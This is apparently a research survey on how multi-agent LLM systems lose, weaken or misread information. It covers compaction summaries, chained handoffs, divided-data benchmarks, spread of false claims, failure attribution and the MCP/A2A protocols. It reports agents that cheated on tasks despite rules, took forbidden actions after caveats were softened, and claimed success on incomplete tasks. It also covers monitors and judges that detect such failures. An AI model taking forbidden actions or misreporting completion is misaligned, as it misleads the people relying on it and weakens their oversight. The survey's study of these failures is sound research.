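In wider tests on three kinds of long session, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting, while two simpler methods without a large language model kept none.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a smaller loss in real coding sessions. Summaries from 44 sessions kept 81% of the 269 instructions that users had given. Wang and colleagues' test was harder in one respect, because an instruction usually appeared only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, much of it assembled from unrelated conversations. In the real sessions, the summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements for what to build,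 but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave out or not touch.

Salle and colleagues also ran agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, one of which prohibited internet access. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. More frequent compaction did not measurably change the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their work in files, but the rules existed only in the context window. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would not detect this loss. The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

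### Conditions and doubts that lose their force

A summary can keep a rule but weaken it, as when the missing security approval became a formality. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, simulated compression over several steps weakened or removed 97.2% of such requirements, and the next agent then chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. With one set of damaged handoffs, the rate was 85.2%, but it fell to zero when the handoffs again fully described the requirement, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime.

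In a related test, restoring only the label that marked the problem as a reason to stop also eliminated forbidden actions, while restoring only the description of what was missing left the rate at 73.4%. These rates partly reflect the setup, because the receiving agent had instructions to trust the handoff and not to treat a caveat as a reason to stop. Prompting the agent to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6%, but the handoff remained just as damaged, so the next agent to use it without such a prompt could still take a forbidden action.

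Restrictions on who may use a fact can disappear in a similar way. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes handoffs that keep a fact but drop a phrase such as "for the scheduler only". If the calendar agent's note about a hospital appointment loses that phrase, the next agent has no sign that the information is private, so it may send the note to the airline.

Summaries also often omit how certain a claim is and where it came from. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) examined a system that interviews one person, extracts the content and answers other people's questions about it. The system's stored records did not adequately separate what the person had stated from what the system had inferred or was unsure about. Its answers presented everything with equal confidence, so the people asking could not tell which claims needed checking.

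*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that even when nothing is summarized, a tool call or a choice passed to another agent shows what the sender decided but not how close the decision was. For example, an agent sends the same flight number whether it had one suitable flight or guessed between two. The paper proposes attaching information from the model's internal state, but its argument is conceptual. A developer could first try asking the agent for the main alternative and the reason for rejecting it.

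### Summaries of summaries

The best evidence on repeated summaries comes from Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026). Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the correct settings of a machine's two dials depend on the state of its lamps. A game's layout changes with each attempt, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help. Each game's rules fit in a 300-character note, and agents that received such a note from the designer nearly always won.

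In the basic chain, eight agents play one life each. Each receives a 300-character note from its predecessor and writes a new one based on that note and its own life. Liu compared this with chains in which the writer or the player could also read the full record of earlier lives, and with a single agent that played all eight lives. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score, out of five, in the last four lives of the ten games where the basic chain lost most.

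| What the player has | What the writer of the note can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played all the earlier lives, so changing agents did not lower the score. Reducing the record to a note once lowered it by 0.82 points. Basing each note on the previous one lowered it by another 1.82 points, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

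The 70% figure may be somewhat high because Liu chose the ten games for their large losses, and some of those losses were probably bad luck. Across all 56 games, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%.

Liu's explanation is that some rules only become clear after several lives. An agent sees a lamp blink, doesn't know that it matters and leaves it out of the note. The next agent sees another clue but has nothing to compare it with. For the two strongest models, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next almost 90% of the time. But a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time.

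Asking writers to revise the old note, mark what they had verified or list open questions made little difference. Longer notes of 1,500 characters raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

All six models tested did worse in the chain than alone, though there was almost no loss on the games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives. For stronger models, the loss was largest on harder games. If the same holds for real work, better models will move the problem to harder tasks without removing it. Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur outside the games.

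### When to pass the file

Liu recommends storing the original record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The next agent's context window still holds only a short note, but the writer can go back to observations that earlier notes left out. This seems most useful for unfinished investigations, such as finding the cause of a software fault, where nobody yet knows which details matter. Much less of the record is needed for a completed task with a clear result.

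Passing a file or a reference to it also makes sense when exact wording or figures matter, or when the sender can't predict what the recipient will need. But access to a file is not always enough. Salle and colleagues saved each agent's full history before compaction and put the file's location in the summary. This didn't improve scores on any benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents already had their work in other files, so they had little to gain. An agent also has no particular reason to search the old history for a rule that its summary left out.

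Rules should therefore go into every message, even when the rest stays in a file. Wang and colleagues did this with a separate program that collects the user's instructions and adds them to each summary. The program kept more than 90% of the instructions, and the model then complied in 93% to 96% of tests.

A whole file can also be too long to read reliably, or contain information the recipient has no right to see. A link to the traveller's diary would give the payment agent the passport date, but also the hospital appointment. It would be safer for the payment agent to ask the calendar agent whether the passport is valid for the trip, and for the calendar agent to answer only that.

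## Do agents use and check what they receive?

A multi-agent system can fail because an agent misuses complete information or accepts false information. Experiments have found both problems. When teams had to combine data split among their members, agents running on the best of three open models gave the right answer 36.9% of the time. In another study, a single planted false claim spread to at least 82% of the agents. Such errors are also hard to trace. The best methods find the exact step responsible for a failure about 55% of the time in one set of runs and 29% of the time in a harder set.

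### Thirty tasks with divided data

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can compute an answer when each holds only part of the data. It used programs to generate 30 kinds of task with exact answers, ten at each of three levels.

At Level I, each agent can reduce its share to a short result. To find the largest number in a long list, for example, each agent sends the largest number in its share to one collector. At Level II, agents depend mainly on their neighbours. To compute a running total, each agent needs the sum of everything before its share, which the agents can pass along a chain. At Level III, any agent may need data from any other, for example when sorting the whole list.

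The groups had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, which communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. Across three models, there were 1,620 experiments, each run once. The agents had no assigned roles and decided what to send and to whom for up to 100 rounds. Each agent then submitted its own answer.

On average, 36.9% of agents had exactly the right answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. These are averages, so it was rarer for every agent to be right. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1.

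| Level | Example | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Largest number | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| II | Running total | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| III | Sorting | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger groups also had more data to process, because each agent's share stayed about the same size. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of dividing it, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent. At Level III, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 80.0% of the time with two agents' worth of data, while two agents succeeded 41.0% of the time, a relative loss of 49%. With 50 agents' worth, the single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time and the group never succeeded. So part of the decline in larger groups comes from the amount of data, and the rest comes from dividing it among agents.

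The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents average 61.7% over the three levels in this comparison, but 34.4% in the main results. The average loss for pairs is about 31% with the first figure and 61% with the second.

Liu and colleagues also found that runs did worse when a leader emerged, meaning an agent that received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. At Level III, none of the runs with a leader succeeded, compared with 33.3% of those without one. They attribute this to the leader being unable to process everything the others send. But this is only a correlation, and if leaders emerged mostly in large groups, those runs would probably have failed anyway. For simple tasks, having a leader is efficient. When DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent and were right 93% of the time.

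### Did the agents have enough information?

The paper's central claim is that agents often gather enough information and then fail to combine it. The main evidence is the gap between two scores,

S = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = y*] and P = (1/N) Σ qᵢ.

The success rate (S) is the share of agents whose answer exactly matches the correct one. The partial correctness score (P) averages a rating between 0 and 1 for each agent's answer. At Level I, an answer gets credit if it is within a set tolerance of the correct one. At Level II, the rating is the fraction of elements that are correct, and at Level III it is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence as a fraction of the whole sequence. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a P of 88.0% and an S of 62.0% at Level I. Liu and colleagues conclude from this 26-point gap that the agents together held nearly all the information they needed.

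The definitions don't support this conclusion. Both scores depend only on the submitted answers, not on what each agent had received. Suppose 100 agents have to find the average of all their numbers. An agent that has heard from only 28 may still submit an average close to the true one, which raises P but not S. At Level III with 50 or more agents, P was 8–16% while S was zero. An agent that had received a tenth of the numbers and sorted them perfectly would score about 10% on P, so these results could come from agents that lacked most of the data.

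The partial scores are also inconsistent with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 averages 58.5% across the three levels but 47.4% across the three ways of communicating, although both averages should cover the same runs.

The logs are better evidence, because they record what each agent received. Liu and colleagues classified 301 runs, of which 148 failed. In 86 of the failures, an agent had all the data but computed the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 112, an agent submitted before it had heard from enough others, even though the prompt warned that no single agent had sufficient information. One agent submitted a checksum, which depends on every piece of data, after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. Both faults occurred in 45 runs, so 41 failures (28%) had a computation error but no early submission.

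Agents do sometimes fail to combine complete information, but in these runs they more often answered too early. An agent that answers too early needs a way to tell that data is missing, whereas one that miscalculates may only need a program to do the arithmetic. A planning round before the exchange helped somewhat, raising DeepSeek-V3.1's success at Level III from 11.5% to 17.8% with direct messages. All three models date from 2025, and Liu and colleagues tested no closed models.

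Other studies describe agents that fail to use the information they have. Chu and Shen's model misread complete tables until it had more room to reason. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of 120 single-agent runs in which failure to act on tool results was a recurring pattern. Agents can therefore ignore information from tools as well as from other agents.

### How errors add up

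The opposite fault is to accept an input that is wrong. Suppose a pipeline has five steps, each step is right 90% of the time, and one error anywhere spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the pipeline succeeds with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Now add a check after each step that repairs half of the errors and never damages correct work. Each step is then right 95% of the time, and the pipeline succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. In general, with *n* steps, an error rate *e* and a repair rate *r*, the probability is

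(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

Errors are independent if an error at one step doesn't make an error at another more likely. Errors by agents that run on the same model may not be independent, because these agents tend to fail on the same things, as GPT-4.1's first votes in HiddenBench showed.

An unchecked pipeline can do better when its steps share weaknesses. If all five steps fail on the same 10% of tasks, the pipeline succeeds 90% of the time, instead of the 59% expected if they fail independently. But a checker that runs on the same model may miss those same errors, and then it adds nothing. The 77% is therefore a poor guide to what a check by another copy of the model would achieve.

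Errors also stop being independent when agents read each other's output. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent treats another's claim as a premise, other agents repeat it, and the claim is stored in shared memory for later use. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), agents may then take their agreement as evidence that the claim is correct, even though every repetition goes back to one source.

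### How one false claim spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

They describe the spread with a model similar to those for infectious disease. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

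sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the chance that one such agent passes the claim on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. In a decentralized group, β was 0.37. An agent that reads messages from three colleagues who have all adopted the claim therefore has a 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, chance of adopting it in the next round.

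| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents with the false claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized, around one hub | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with sideways messages | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Decentralized | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The values of δ imply that agents abandoned the claim in at most 2.5% of rounds, so further discussion did almost nothing to correct it.

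Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams amplified errors the least of all the teams they studied, whereas in Xie and colleagues' centralized groups the claim spread to every agent. Both results make sense if a hub stops the errors it recognises and passes on the rest. The hub would then be a good place for a careful check.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues add software that tracks each claim across messages and intervenes when a suspect one starts to spread. In their tests, this kept the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. These results come from planted claims, and an agent's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Errors can also fade as they pass along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a measure that is below 1 when errors fade and above 1 when they grow.

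### Can another agent catch the error?

A reviewing agent can catch errors, but one that reads only the conversation may do no better than chance. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task incomplete, reports no error and ends with a fluent reply. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B and served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run succeeded if the database was in the right state at the end.

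A second model, Mistral-24B, read each conversation and judged whether the agent had failed. It labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have been right 90% of the time. A fairer measure is how often the judge rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one. Mistral-24B scored 0.433 (95% confidence interval 0.358 to 0.501), while guessing would score 0.5. Naagarajan and Streif also cite a test of five judges with five prompts each on a related benchmark, where no combination scored above 0.65.

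The judge's difficulty is understandable, because a successful conversation and a failed one can end with the same polite handoff to a human, and the evidence of which was which was in the database. In the passport example, a reviewer that reads "flight booked, fare paid" has no reason to object unless it can also open the diary.

Reviewers with access to the evidence can do much better. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that decide whether a software task failed because of the agent's mistake or a defect in the task. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex, could run code and tests and read error logs. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.833, close to the 0.929 between people. But the ability to run code didn't help every model, and weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. The two studies used different models and tasks, so access to evidence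 may explain only part of the difference in their results.

A monitor can use the agent's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it works, instead of the conversation. Naagarajan and Streif built one that compares these activations with those from successful runs. It scored 0.787 on the same test as the judge. But in a system that rarely fails, most of its alarms would be false. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor flags 10% of the good ones, it catches about 32 failures and raises 95 false alarms. They therefore recommend using it to decide which runs a person should look at first.

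Most of these tests examine finished runs, so they don't show how often a reviewer inside a pipeline would stop an error in time. Runs can also fail even when agents check each other's work. In Silo-Bench, agents did some form of verification in 98.7% of successful runs and in 95.9% of failed ones. Asking other agents to confirm an answer doesn't help much if they are missing the same data or have made the same mistake.

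### Tracing a failure to its source

After a failure, developers want to know which agent caused it and at which step. Who&When, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, is the standard test of whether a method can find both from the log. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from hand-crafted ones, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

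Identifying the agent at fault is much easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 6.9%. A judge can often blame the right agent for the wrong reason, which is of limited use to someone fixing the system.

Newer models and methods have improved step accuracy considerably. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the log into a graph that links each piece of work to the earlier output it reused. The model then works backwards from the failure along these links and checks each one against the log.

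| Method | Exact step, automatically generated teams | Exact step, hand-crafted teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule (always the first step, or always the last) | 16% | 12% |
| Original Who&When results | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with the raw log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with the graph | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The way a log is presented can matter as much as the model. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the first set rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Accuracy has improved less on the hand-crafted runs, where an earlier method with the much older GPT-4o also reached 29.3% (17 of 58 runs).

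The fixed rules in the table come from Naagarajan and Streif, who recommend comparing every method with a rule that never reads the log. On the hand-crafted runs, always naming the last step beats the original results. In three sets of their own customer-service runs, the same rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and by convention the point where they stopped gets the label.

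Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the 596 failed runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent failed to do something it could still have done. Many information-sharing failures are like this. For example, the calendar agent could have sent the passport's expiry date at any time before the purchase, so no single step made the failure inevitable. Other failures have several causes. In TRAIL, another collection of agent logs, 81% of the 143 runs contain more than one marked error.

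Logs may also lack the necessary evidence. The Who&When logs show what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the cases can't be settled reliably from such records. They collected 220 failed runs that included the agents' inputs and details of each system's setup. Given this material, their method identified the exact step at fault 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the figure to 33%. A developer who wants to find information failures should therefore record what each agent could see, since an output alone can't show whether the agent ignored a fact or never received it.

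Chen and colleagues also had to decide which agent is responsible when a second agent should have caught the first one's mistake. They assign the failure to the verifier if its job was to check the claim and it missed the error, because the system could still have recovered until then. This rule is sensible for repairing checks, but it can direct attention away from the agent that made the error. Even the expert annotators often disagreed about the decisive step, with first-round agreement of 0.64 on the same scale as kappa.

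*Who&When Pro* avoids much of this ambiguity by creating failures with known causes. It replays part of a successful run, then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the error makes it fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because existing methods already find nearly all the causes in them. Finding one injected error in one agent's log may therefore be close to solved, but injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) approaches the harder multi-agent cases by auditing how each agent used the information it had.

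A developer's account in Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* shows why it can be hard for agents to check what they receive. The developer's system answered questions such as whether to rewrite a program in another language. An "Advocate" agent argued for the proposal and a "Skeptic" argued against it. A "Synthesizer" then weighed their two briefs without seeing the research behind them, and its conclusions kept favoring one side.

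The cause was a search tool that returned three or four solid pieces of evidence for each of the Advocate's searches but only one generic result for the Skeptic, whose search terms matched the data poorly. The Synthesizer gave more weight to the Advocate's better-sourced brief, which was reasonable given the information it had. No step reported an error, and the developer found the problem only by reading the tool outputs one by one.

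The account isn't entirely consistent, since the developer complains that answers leaned against proposals, but a weak Skeptic should have made them lean in favour. Sentry also has a commercial interest, since it sells monitoring software. Even so, the mechanism is plausible, and a reviewer that read only the final answer or the two briefs could easily have missed it. If each brief had listed its searches and the number of useful results, the Synthesizer could have asked the Skeptic to search again.

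## Why do systems from different makers misread one another?

An agent can receive a message intact and still misunderstand it when its maker and the sender's maker gave the same word or number different meanings. The two main protocols (agreed rules for the form and order of messages) now connecting agents and tools leave much of a message's meaning to free text, which a language model has to interpret. That text is often wrong; in a survey of 10,831 servers that offer tools to agents, about a third misdescribed what a parameter meant.

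### Four levels of agreement

Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange information and interpret it the same way. It requires agreement at four levels. First, the systems need a working connection, so that one can reach the other and prove its identity. Unconnected military databases fail at this level. Second, they need a common message format, so that the recipient can find each field. Third, they must give each field the same meaning. Fourth, they must agree on the purpose of the message, such as whether it reports a fault or orders a repair.

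Suppose a retailer's support agent asks a maintenance company's agent in January to repair some card terminals. The retailer's ticket system treats priority 1 as the most urgent, writes the day before the month and measures time in hours. The maintenance company's system treats priority 1 as the least urgent, writes the month before the day and measures time in minutes.

| Field | Value sent | What the retailer means | What the maintenance company reads |
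|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1 | Most urgent of five levels | Least urgent of five levels |
| Needed by | 03/02 | 3 February | 2 March |
| Time out of service | 48 | 48 hours | 48 minutes |

The connection works, and all three values pass the maintenance company's checks, which require a whole number from 1 to 5, a date and a number. The company's agent files the ticket and reports success. Neither side sees an error, but the repair is now at the bottom of the queue with a deadline a month too late.

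Testing can miss this kind of mismatch. If the sender and recipient use five-point scales that run in opposite directions, the recipient treats a value *x* as the sender would treat 6 − *x*. A developer who tests the connection with a priority 3 ticket gets the right result, because 6 − 3 = 3. The error is largest for the most and least urgent tickets.

The receiving agent can also misread the purpose of a message. If the maintenance agent mostly handles requests for quotations, it may reply with a price and wait for approval, while the retailer's agent has no indication that approval is needed.

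### Agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers worked on these problems long before language models. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US military research programme in the early 1990s. Each KQML message began with a performative, a word such as "tell", "ask-one" or "subscribe" that stated the message's purpose. Other fields named the language of the content and its ontology, a shared vocabulary that defined the terms. The maintenance ticket could have named an ontology in which priority 1 meant most urgent. But early KQML didn't define its performatives precisely, and projects developed incompatible dialects.

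The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and universities founded in 1996, tried to fix this with formal logic. Its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, defined about 20 kinds of message by what the sender had to believe and intend. In slightly simplified form, agent *i* could inform agent *j* of a fact *p* only if

Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bⱼp ∨ Bⱼ¬p),

where Bᵢp means that *i* believes *p*. In words, the sender has to believe the fact and must not think that the recipient already has a view on it.

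Developers couldn't check whether another company's agent followed the rule, because they would have had to know what the agent believed, and a program's beliefs don't appear in its messages. The computer scientist Munindar Singh made this objection in 1998 and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, which an outsider can observe. The existing definitions also assumed that agents were sincere, and someone still had to write an ontology for every subject. Some researchers used FIPA-ACL, but many of them treated the performatives as convenient labels and ignored the logic. Most companies connected their software in simpler ways.

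### How an agent calls a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, which handles connections within the agent's software, calls them. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification dated 28 July, sets out the exchange.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which specifies the parameters the tool accepts and their types. The model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the parameters, and the client sends the call. The server returns text, structured data or both. It may also request more input, such as a username, before it can finish. If the server publishes an optional output schema, its results must conform to that schema, and the client should check that they do.

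Errors come in two kinds. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, such as by naming a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means the tool received a proper request but could not carry it out, for example because the departure date was in the past. The client should pass execution errors to the model, which can then correct the value and try again.

The model therefore has to choose the tool, supply the values and interpret the result, relying on the descriptions for all three. One of the specification's own examples shows how little a schema specifies. A weather tool's output schema requires a numeric temperature, but the word "celsius" appears only in the field's free-text description. A server that returned 72, in Fahrenheit, on a warm day in New York would pass the check. Another example on the same page reports the weather in Fahrenheit, so an agent with both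 tools would have to read the text to keep the two units apart.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July revision removed the sessions that linked one call to the next. If an agent fills a shopping basket over several calls, the server now returns an identifier for the basket, and the model has to keep track of it and include it in each later call. If a summary dropped the identifier, the agent would lose access to a basket that the server still holds.

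### How one agent delegates to another

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents with other agents. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), every pair of agents from different companies needed its own integration code before A2A. For 20 systems, that could mean 190 separate connections (20 × 19 / 2), whereas with a common protocol each system needs only one.

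The client discovers a remote agent by fetching its Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's skills, each with a description, example requests and accepted formats, and includes instructions for connecting and signing in. The client then sends a message with text, files or structured data. The remote agent either answers directly or creates a task, which moves through defined states such as "working" and "completed". If the agent needs more information, it can set the task to "input required" and wait. The output arrives as an artifact, such as a document or a data file. When something goes wrong, the task ends as "failed" or "rejected", or the client receives a named error, for instance when it writes to a task that has already ended.

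The client never sees the remote agent's tools, memory or plan. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide, that this is the main difference from MCP and explains much of what seems excessive in the protocol. But it also means that "completed" is only the remote agent's own account of its work. The maintenance agent would mark the misread repair request as completed as soon as it had filed the ticket.

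A2A relies on the model's interpretation even more than MCP does. The client's model has to judge whether a skill fits the job from a short description, and Ghumare considers the example requests on an agent's card closer to advertising than to documentation. The remote agent's model then has to infer what the client wants from the message. Each message has a role that marks whether it comes from the client or the remote agent, but it has no standard field like KQML's performative or ontology. The "input required" state lets an agent ask about an unclear field, but an agent will not use it if it misreads a field without detecting any ambiguity, for example by taking priority 1 to mean least urgent.

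### Where the protocols stand in late 2026

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported A2A's move there in August, and by October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations. As of November, A2A's stable version is 1.0.1 and version 1.1 is close to release, according to Rijo. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced that month that it would publish two versions a year, the next on 30 March 2027. A2A's card address follows a published internet convention for such files, and version 1.0 registers that address and its own file type in the internet's official lists.

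IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, one of the rivals, lasted about five months. It appeared in March 2025 and overlapped heavily with A2A. In August, its team stopped active development and began contributing to A2A instead (martyn, *MCP, A2A, and Where ACP Went*, 2026). AGNTCY, a project from Cisco for connecting agents, also moved to the Linux Foundation. The Letter Two expected the foundation to stay neutral and support both AGNTCY and A2A (*Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY*, 2025).

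MCP is widely used. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reports that by February 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software kits 97 million times a month and had published more than 10,000 servers. A2A's use is harder to judge. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports that the large cloud platforms have built it in and that companies in several industries run it in production. But an organisation can support a standard without using it much, and Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely built systems of agents designed to coordinate.

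Only one published catalogue challenges such claims, and it comes from outside the foundation. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, by the directory APIs.io, found cards from only 421 providers in its network.

*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* reports that only 258 of the 421 cards pass every structural check against version 1.0.0. But one of the faults it lists is the use of a field called "supportedInterfaces", which Rijo and Ghumare both say version 1.0 introduced. The checker seems to apply part of an older format under the new version's name, which would make this another case of two systems interpreting the same format differently. Some of the cards it rejects may be correct, so the true share of valid cards is uncertain.

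### Measured failures

The best evidence on errors of meaning comes from tool descriptions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers in *From Docs to Descriptions* and found wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 of them (32%). They also found that 3,093 (29%) lacked a description of what the tool returns, though the two groups may overlap. A model has no access to a tool's code, so it can't detect such a mistake before calling the tool.

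The researchers then altered tool descriptions in a controlled test and recorded which tools the models chose. Defects in describing what a tool is for had the largest effect, at 11.6%, followed by inaccuracies, at 8.8%. When several servers did the same job, the one whose description met the researchers' standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Careful descriptions therefore help developers get their tools chosen, but models that choose by description can also pick a well-described tool over a better one.

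A call can also succeed technically without doing what the agent needed. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through both its screen and MCP tools, counts a call as successful if it ran and returned no error, and treats whether it achieved its aim as a separate question. The agents ended 67 of 309 tasks (21.7%) in false success with a reasoning model and 102 (33.0%) with a non-reasoning one.

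Those figures show that an agent's own report of success is weak evidence that it succeeded, which matters for a protocol in which the remote agent declares its task completed. They don't measure misread tools. The reasoning model used MCP tools in only 55 tasks and the other model in 32, so at least 12 and 70 of their false successes, respectively, involved no tool call.

Tests across different makers' software mainly check connection and format. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0 Final Released* describes a test kit that runs set scenarios between A2A software written in Java, Python, TypeScript and other languages, and checks that each follows the protocol. The maintenance ticket would pass such a test because it doesn't break the protocol.

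### Changes that raise no error

Two systems that read each other's messages correctly today may stop doing so after an update. Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 A2A guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details. MCP changes quickly too. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (March 2026) describes a typical exchange that begins with the two sides negotiating a version. The July revision of MCP removed that step, and each request now carries its version number.

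Version numbers turn many of these changes into visible errors. If an A2A client doesn't state a version, the server assumes 0.3, and a server that supports only 1.0 refuses the request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also has an error code for unsupported versions, and it permanently reserves the codes of earlier versions so that they can't be reused with new meanings.

Other changes can go unnoticed. The Agentic AI Foundation lists A2A's new names for task states, such as "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" for what used to be "completed". If a developer updates the connection but leaves in code that waits for the old name, the program may keep waiting after the task has ended.

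Changes in meaning are even harder to detect, because a protocol's version number covers only the protocol. Suppose the weather server switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The tool keeps its name, the temperature is still a number, and every result still fits the schema. Only the description changes, if the provider updates it. MCP servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes, but the standard fields of a tool's definition don't include a version number to mark the switch.

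### Can a capable model interpret anything?

In *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents*, Google argues for flexibility on the grounds that conventional software interfaces are rigid and that treating an agent like one severely limits what it can do. The argument has considerable merit. A model that reads "priority 1, all our tills are down" may well realise that the job is urgent whatever the number means. No committee has to define every term in advance, the work that held FIPA-ACL back. A strict format also can't carry information its designer didn't foresee, and Cemri and colleagues doubted that a standard one would have helped the agents in their traces.

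The case against is that flexible reading removes the errors that would have exposed a mismatch. Dates show how. Suppose the retailer writes the day first, the maintenance company's program expects the month first, and every date in the year is equally likely. On 221 of 365 dates, the day is above 12, so the program finds an impossible month and reports an error. On 132 dates, it silently reads the wrong date, and on the remaining 12, such as 3 March, the order makes no difference. The chance that five random dates in a row raise no error is

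(144/365)⁵ ≈ 0.01.

A developer would almost certainly discover the mismatch in date formats within the first few tickets. A language model reading the same tickets can interpret 25/02 as 25 February without flagging a problem, since no other reading is possible. It then reads 03/02 as 2 March instead of 3 February, and nobody has been warned. A very capable model might infer from the earlier tickets that this sender puts the day first, but only if those tickets are in its context window.

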